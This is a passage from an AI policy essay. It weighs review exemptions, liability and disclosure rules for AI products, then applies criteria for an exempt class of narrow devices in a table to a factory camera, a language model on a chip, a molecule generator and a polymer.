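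Everything below the compute threshold would be exempt, though *Certified Safe* acknowledges that compute might not be an adequate way to filter out safe models. It supports the approach by citing American commercial aviation, which by its count had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the plane in 2017 as an amendment to a design it certified in 1967. Exempting some products lets scarce reviewers focus on the most dangerous ones, but someone has to set the threshold well and notice when a product crosses it.

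Others would allow no exemptions for general models. Such a model has no single use and no list of outputs, so an authority has no basis for a limit. California's November recommendations come close to this position, though they do not call it approval. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would prevent companies from designing a product to stay just below a threshold, and the Hugging Face attack shows how much a threshold can miss.

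If every altered copy of a small open model needed its own review, the volume would overload inspectors in the way Carpenter describes. A workable rule would probably require a review of each base model and only a notice for minor variants, but that is already a kind of exemption. A rule confined to general models would not affect the bolt camera.

A third school would do without approval and rely on liability or on each industry's regulators. Companies could release products without waiting, and courts could deal with harms that no reviewer foresaw. An inspector of machine tools also knows more about those machines than a new AI agency would. This approach suits inert devices unusually well, because investigators can reproduce an error in a fixed model and easily identify the maker.

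Liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. Suppose a company with $20 million in assets sells a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, but the company can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected cost is only $2,000. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though insurers would also have trouble estimating the probability. Liability alone is therefore more convincing as a safeguard for cameras than for molecule generators.

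According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, California's SB 53 lets frontier companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives the state power to check. The report presents this as a middle course between regulating too early, which may lock in bad policy, and regulating too late, which may leave people exposed. It acknowledges that California will need stronger oversight later. For a class with no safety record yet, starting with disclosure seems sensible, provided the possible harm is small enough to learn from.

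Carpenter points out that approval coexists with liability in many industries. A drug company, for example, can be sued over an approved drug. An exemption from review should likewise leave the maker liable, since the possibility of a lawsuit is part of what makes skipping review reasonable.

### Criteria for an exempt class

The five premises lead to rules for who may enter the class, what they must show and how they leave it.

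A device belongs to the class if it is finished and has a stated use and all five properties. Its maker can list its possible outputs and show that the worst sequence of outputs, across every copy in service, would cause a loss below a fixed limit. With 300 clean reviews of similar devices, that limit would be about $10 million on the illustrative figures.

**Evidence.** The maker chooses the highest failure rate that keeps the loss below the limit, and an independent laboratory runs tests to support that rate. The number of tests must be at least three divided by the rate, with no failures, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 3,000 tests. The tests must cover every condition in the stated use, such as each type of coating. The maker also deposits the weights and training records with the authority, so that an inspector can search them for hidden behaviour when better tools become available.

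Under a notice requirement, the maker files the device's hash, use, outputs and test results before the first sale, and reports where the copies go. Experience with GRAS ingredients suggests that notice works only if failing to file carries a real penalty. Filing should cost far less than the $50,000 review it replaces.

Any change to the weights, thresholds, surrounding program, ports or stated use ends the exemption until the maker files a new notice. The new version must meet the original limits, and the authority compares it with the first version it examined. A maker can describe planned changes in the first notice.

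The exemption ends after a fixed term, perhaps five years. It ends earlier if the certificate for the tamper protection lapses or someone demonstrates a practical way to defeat the protection. Renewal requires new tests under current conditions.

**Revocation.** The authority can withdraw approval for one product, or for the whole class if members cause a harm that was not on the list. It withholds new permits for devices already in use, and the maker pays to replace those devices from its mandatory insurance.

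The table applies these rules to the four test cases. It assumes the chip's adapters are permanently off and the maker has built the chip into a sealed device with a keyboard and screen.

| | Factory camera | Language model in a chip | Molecule generator | AI-designed polymer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Yes for furniture bolts, if a worker removes the rejects; no if the signal drives a gate | No: nobody can list its outputs or their worst effects | No: its possible outputs include nerve agents | No: it contains no AI system |
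| Evidence | At least 3,000 defective bolts for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, plus proof that it has two outputs and no memory | Capability tests of the device, which may not be able to rule out serious harm | No available filter could show that every output is harmless | Chemical tests, including particles and breakdown products |
| Notice | Hash, use, test results and location of each camera | The same, as part of a full review | The same, as part of a full review | To the chemicals regulator, with the polymer's identity |
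| Modification | New notice for a new network, threshold or use | New review for a new chip, a working adapter or a data port | New review for new training data or a wider output format | New assessment if the recipe or the form changes |
| Expiry | Five years, or when the seal's certificate lapses | Sooner, because new prompts can get more out of it | Sooner, as laboratory work gets easier | When new evidence appears about the whole life of the product |
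| Revocation | No new permit; workers inspect by hand | No new permit, though others can still run the same model | No new permit, though users keep the structures it produced | Ban on sales, though the plastic remains in use |
| Result | Exempt for the stated use | Individual review | Individual review | Outside the class; chemicals law applies |

Because the camera operates a gate, it falls outside the class even where a wrong movement could only spoil a bolt. An authority could reasonably create a related class for devices whose only action is harmless, under the machine-safety rules that already cover gates. A molecule generator restricted to one family of plastics might also qualify, and its maker could apply for approval of that version separately.
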